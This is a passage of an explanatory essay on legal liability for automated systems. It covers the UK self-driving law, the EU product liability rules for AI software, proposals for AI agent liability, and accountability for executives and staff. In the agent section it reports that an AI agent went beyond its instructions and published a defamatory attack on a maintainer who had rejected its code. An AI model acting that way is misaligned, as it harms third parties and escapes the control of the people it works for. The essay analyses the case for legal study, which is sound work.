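A car qualifies only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in immediately. The immunity therefore doesn't cover people who have to supervise the car, such as Uber's operator in Tempe or a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. The Act also restricts marketing so that drivers don't confuse the two kinds of car. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), a business may not promote driver assistance in a way that could make people think they don't need to pay attention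 to the road.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway and approaches roadworks it can't handle. It issues a *transition demand*, an instruction to the user to take over by the end of a set period. Under the Act, the transport secretary must set requirements that, as far as reasonably practicable, give the user enough time to prepare and take control, but the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds. The demand must be perceptible to anyone who may legally use the car, including people with disabilities. The car must keep driving safely until the period ends, alert the user again at that point, and deal safely with the situation if the user still hasn't responded.

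Her immunity depends on when the offence happens and what caused it:

| Situation | Does she answer for the driving? |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | No |
| The car drifts into another lane during the transition period | No |
| She takes over in time, but the car has left her too close to a lorry and she hits it | Only if her own driving also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver |
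| She ignores the demand and an offence happens after the period ends | Yes, unless it results from the car failing to deal safely with her not responding |

The third row is close to the test of what a competent person could have done in the same position. It would protect a driver who was handed control when the situation was already dangerous. Under the last row, she remains accountable for ignoring a warning, but the car must still respond safely if the user has fainted.

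To claim the immunity in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not run out. She would normally need the car's data to do this. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows regulations that make the company share data with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers, but it doesn't list the user. The list is not exhaustive, so the regulations could include her, and probably should, given what happened to sub-postmasters who had to disprove Horizon's figures without Fujitsu's records.

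One objection to moving accountability is that users will grow careless. If the car really doesn't need anyone to watch the road, it matters little that the user stops watching. The Act also partly answers the objection by leaving her responsible for things she can still control. She must have a valid licence, be fit to drive, stay awake and remain in the driving seat. The Department for Transport adds that she must insure the car, keep it roadworthy, secure its load and make sure children wear seatbelts. She still may not use a mobile phone, and she is responsible for tolls and for where she leaves the car parked. She also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't approved to.

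### What the company answers for

Every approved car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer. This company must be reputable, adequately funded and competent to do the job. It has general responsibility for ensuring the car still meets the self-driving test. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the transport secretary can order the company to prevent similar offences, make it compensate road users, fine it, or suspend the car's approval.

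The company's criminal liability differs from a human driver's. In Britain, a person who causes a death by dangerous driving can go to prison for life. If a self-driving car drives just as badly, the Act provides mainly civil penalties for the company, though prosecutors could still consider general offences such as corporate manslaughter. The Act's harshest penalties are for giving the government false safety information or withholding information it requires. These crimes carry a maximum sentence of five years, which rises to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone.

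These offences could create a new moral crumple zone inside the company. Regulations may require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it provides. If that information is false, the nominee also commits the offence, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. The Act allows a court to convict her even when the company has a successful defence. She must consent to the nomination. The Act does not expressly guarantee her access to the engineers' test results or the right to stop a misleading report, but the regulations could require both.

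Cars that travel with nobody ready to take over will also need a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems. This raises the further objection that organisations using a system will blame its vendor for their own choices. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a hypothetical automated lorry that returns to its depot with a sensor covered in mud. Nobody cleans the sensor, and when the lorry leaves at 5 a.m., it fails to detect another vehicle correctly.

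The operator could hardly call that a software failure. But the developer might also be at fault if its software let the lorry leave with a blocked sensor. Under the Act, the developer is spared penalties for a traffic offence only if the operator's failure to follow its licensing rules was the whole cause. So neither company can count on avoiding responsibility by blaming the other.

Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes that a 2018 law already requires insurers to compensate people hurt in accidents involving automated vehicles. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to wait for that to be settled.

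Nobody in Britain can use the new immunity yet, because the transport secretary cannot approve any car as self-driving until Parliament accepts a statement of safety principles. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In June 2026 the transport minister Simon Lightwood announced a consultation on a draft of the statement in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September. In October the department still had to analyse the responses, and it planned another consultation around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according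 to its *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU has taken a broader approach to compensation by revising its Product Liability Directive to explicitly treat software, including AI systems, as a product. The revised directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

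Suppose a developer updates an AI system that looks for brain bleeds, and the new version misses most bleeds in scans from one brand of scanner. A radiologist also misses one of these bleeds, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient has to prove that the system was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single missed bleed wouldn't prove a defect, because even a good system misses some.

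The evidence he needs is probably in the developer's test records. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The directive also makes some facts easier to prove:

| What the patient can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The system was defective |
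| The system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The system was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The system was defective |
| The system was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

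The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Even so, the patient would be in a far better position than the sub-postmasters were.

The directive also makes the common practice of blaming the overseer less effective. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause the damage, the developer still owes the victim full compensation. It can't pay the patient less because the radiologist should have caught the error, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. By contrast, Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation in the Florida case. Under the directive, a court may still reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, so people have some reason to use products carefully.

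The directive would not help the bank's customer. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss such as a bounced-payment fee. It also targets manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A deployer such as the bank is not liable merely for using the model, though it could be if it made or substantially modified the model. The directive does not cover the manager's choice of 300 accounts a day.

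A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have covered more of these choices. It dealt with fault-based claims, including some against deployers. In certain cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The customer therefore has to rely on his contract with the bank or on national negligence rules.

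Strict liability need not make developers withdraw useful products, as its critics worry, if developers can pass the cost on to buyers. Suppose a self-driving feature causes 20 serious crashes a year, and the human drivers it replaces would have caused 100. At $1 million per crash, its maker owes $20 million a year that it did not owe before, but car owners and their insurers save $100 million. They could cover the maker's bill through higher prices and still be $80 million better off.

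The worry is more serious when the people who benefit are not the ones who pay. A hospital that buys an AI system to find early cancers may gain little money from it, even if it saves many patients, so the hospital might refuse to pay enough to cover the developer's liability. The EU directive limits the problem by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also generally exempts developers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exemption leaves some victims of unforeseeable failures without compensation, much as Matthias feared.

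### Three proposals for AI agents

An AI agent complicates these rules because it chooses its own steps towards a goal someone else set. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had written and published a "hit piece" about him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog. The operator had given it few instructions and did not review the article before it appeared. Suppose the article contains false claims and a court puts the harm at $10,000.

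Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would start by working out how the operator and the agent had been interacting. Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction:

- In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies if the tool is defective.
- In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person carries it out.
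- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the goal with one that nobody gave it.

A court would classify each harmful step using a log of the agent's instructions and actions. When the operator told the agent to fix bugs and write about its work, the two were planning collaboratively. In Yao's analysis, the agent began to drift when it responded to criticism of its code with a personal attack. Publishing the attack raised a design question, because the agent could do something legally risky without asking anyone.

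The developer or deployer might have to pay most of the $10,000 if the system let the agent publish such claims without permission limits or a review step. The operator would bear a larger share if he had knowingly let the agent publish that way or ignored warning signs. Yao gives no formula for dividing the amount.

Yao bases the rules on analogies with human workers. A client usually isn't liable for the methods of an independent contractor, and an employer isn't liable for an employee who abandons the job to pursue something of his own. These analogies explain why the operator might escape liability, but not why the developer should pay. In the human cases, the contractor or employee would pay, but an AI agent has no money, so Yao has to rely on product liability and the developer's duty to build in safeguards.

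Yao proposes that a reasonable agent should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain it is, check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a reliable log. If the company that controls the log has left parts out, a court could hold the gaps against the company. Users who knowingly turn off a safeguard may have to bear more of the loss, which gives them a reason to stay careful. But Yao accepts that users may come to approve confirmation requests out of habit. An agent that asked for 300 approvals a day would put its user in the same position as the bank reviewer.

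The *Canine Agentic Framework*, which Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School developed with two colleagues, begins with a simpler question, which is whether there is an owner to sue. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* explains that it sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by whether a responsible person controls them:

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot offers a discount the airline doesn't want to honour | Fox: an agent spreads false rumours about a programmer |
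| More dangerous | Pitbull: an army uses an AI system | Wolf: an agent empties somebody's crypto wallet |

Weinstock's fox is evidently the same agent that attacked the maintainer. If it has no owner, the maintainer has nobody to sue and bears the $10,000 loss himself. But Yao cites a later post in which the maintainer reported that the operator had come forward. The agent itself had not changed, but it then looks more like a Pomeranian because people knew whom to hold responsible.

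Weinstock suggests that websites could turn away agents that don't carry the equivalent of a dog collar identifying their owner. This would make it easier to find a defendant, but the collar might name the wrong person. A company could register an agent under a junior employee's name even though her manager chose the agent and its permissions. The collar would need to identify whoever can restrict the agent or switch it off.

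*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law already has ways to connect an agent's conduct to people. A company can be guilty of a crime although it has no mind, and employers routinely pay for employees' acts that the employers didn't foresee. The paper proposes that courts treat AI agents similarly, as the means by which identifiable people and organisations act. A court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the agent has intentions.

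The law firm article by Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, lists the five factors that Gervais and Nay would consider: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was deployed. The agent in this case went well beyond its instructions and found another way to respond when the maintainer rejected its code. Those facts might help the maintainer show that the attack was deliberate, but they would not by themselves settle who pays. The operator is the most obvious candidate because he put the agent to work, though a court could also find the developer responsible.

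| Proposal | What decides the case | Who probably pays the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *Acting with AI* | Where the agent departed from its task, and who should have prevented it | The developer or deployer if safeguards were missing, with a share for the operator if he knowingly gave up control |
| Canine Agentic Framework | Whether the agent has an identifiable owner | The operator if anyone can find him, otherwise nobody |
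| *The Phantom Agent* | Whose conduct existing law takes the agent's acts to be | Probably the operator, possibly with the developer |

Weinstock is open to giving AI agents a legal status like a corporation's, so that people could sue agents that have no owner. Gervais and Nay think this is unnecessary. Such a status could also help real owners escape liability, because a judgment against an agent with no money would be worthless. The owners would have to fund or insure the agent for victims to gain anything.

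Some courts and lawmakers have refused to let companies blame AI systems for harm. California now bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

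None of the three proposals pays much attention to working conditions. Yao comes closest, by making the developer more responsible when an AI system hides its uncertainty from a professional who relies on it. That would help a reviewer who lacked information, but it would do less for one who had clear information and only 96 seconds to read it, or who feared that disagreeing would hurt her bonus.

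### Naming an executive

British financial regulators have a way to hold the people who set those conditions accountable. After the 2008 financial crisis, senior bankers escaped penalties partly because nobody could show which of them had been responsible for a particular failure. The Senior Managers regime, which began for banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, requires each firm to record in advance what each of its top executives is responsible for.

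If the firm then breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the executive responsible for that area, but only if they prove that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. An earlier version of this rule would have required bank executives to prove that they *had* taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement shortly after the regime began. The nominated individual in a self-driving car company, who may have much less power than a bank executive, will have to prove her own diligence.

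The regime can also hold executives accountable when they blame a vendor. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts properly. TSB had outsourced much of the work to SABIS, a technology company owned by its parent group. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly, including checking SABIS's assurance that it was ready. He could have demanded better evidence before the move, even though he could not have fixed every fault in the platform.

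Under such a regime, the fraud-screening bank would have to record which executive is responsible for reviewing its model. Suppose she learns from a test that reviewers miss 70 percent of planted errors when they spend 96 seconds on each account. She could reduce the queue, pay for more reviewers or stop the automatic freezes. If she did nothing and the bank broke its duties to customers, she would struggle to show that she had acted reasonably. If she had asked for more staff and the board had refused, regulators would have reason to examine the board's conduct.

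Naming an executive does not guarantee that anyone will penalise her. Regulators have brought few cases like Abarca's, and a cautious executive may spend more effort on documenting reasonable steps than on taking them. But the regime at least holds someone accountable who is senior enough to change the arrangement, whereas the reviewer would still have to clear 300 accounts a day however carefully she documented her objections.

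### Honest mistakes and recklessness

Even if the executive answers for the quota, the bank still has to decide how to treat the reviewer when she makes a mistake. Aviation uses an approach called *just culture*, which a 2014 EU regulation defines as a culture in which staff are not punished for actions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

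The psychologist James Reason, whose work shaped this idea, recommended asking whether a similarly qualified colleague might have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, punishing one person would leave the next just as likely to make the mistake. Like the competent-person test, this test would clear a reviewer who honestly missed the duplicated transfer, but probably not one who approved her whole queue without looking. It is harder to apply to a reviewer who skips files because all her colleagues do so to meet the quota. She knowingly breaks a rule, but by Reason's test, the bank should probably examine the quota before disciplining her.

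Protection from punishment encourages people to report mistakes. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally won't fine her or suspend her licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or aircraft accidents.

Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect aviation staff who report incidents. According to the country's air traffic control service, reports from its controllers then rose from about 15 in a year to more than 900. The increase suggests that the old rules had kept controllers from reporting most of the problems they knew about, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

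A just culture also depends on who decides whether a mistake was honest. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that this matters more than exactly where the line between honest and reckless mistakes falls. At the bank, the manager who chose the quota would have an interest in calling a missed error reckless, so somebody outside his department should decide. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, inspectors investigate the causes of serious crashes without assigning blame, and a separate regulator can impose penalties.

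At the bank, protected reports would also make it harder for executives to avoid accountability. If a reviewer can admit that she wrongly froze an account because the software counted a transfer twice, the executive responsible for the system learns about the fault and can no longer claim that nobody reported it.
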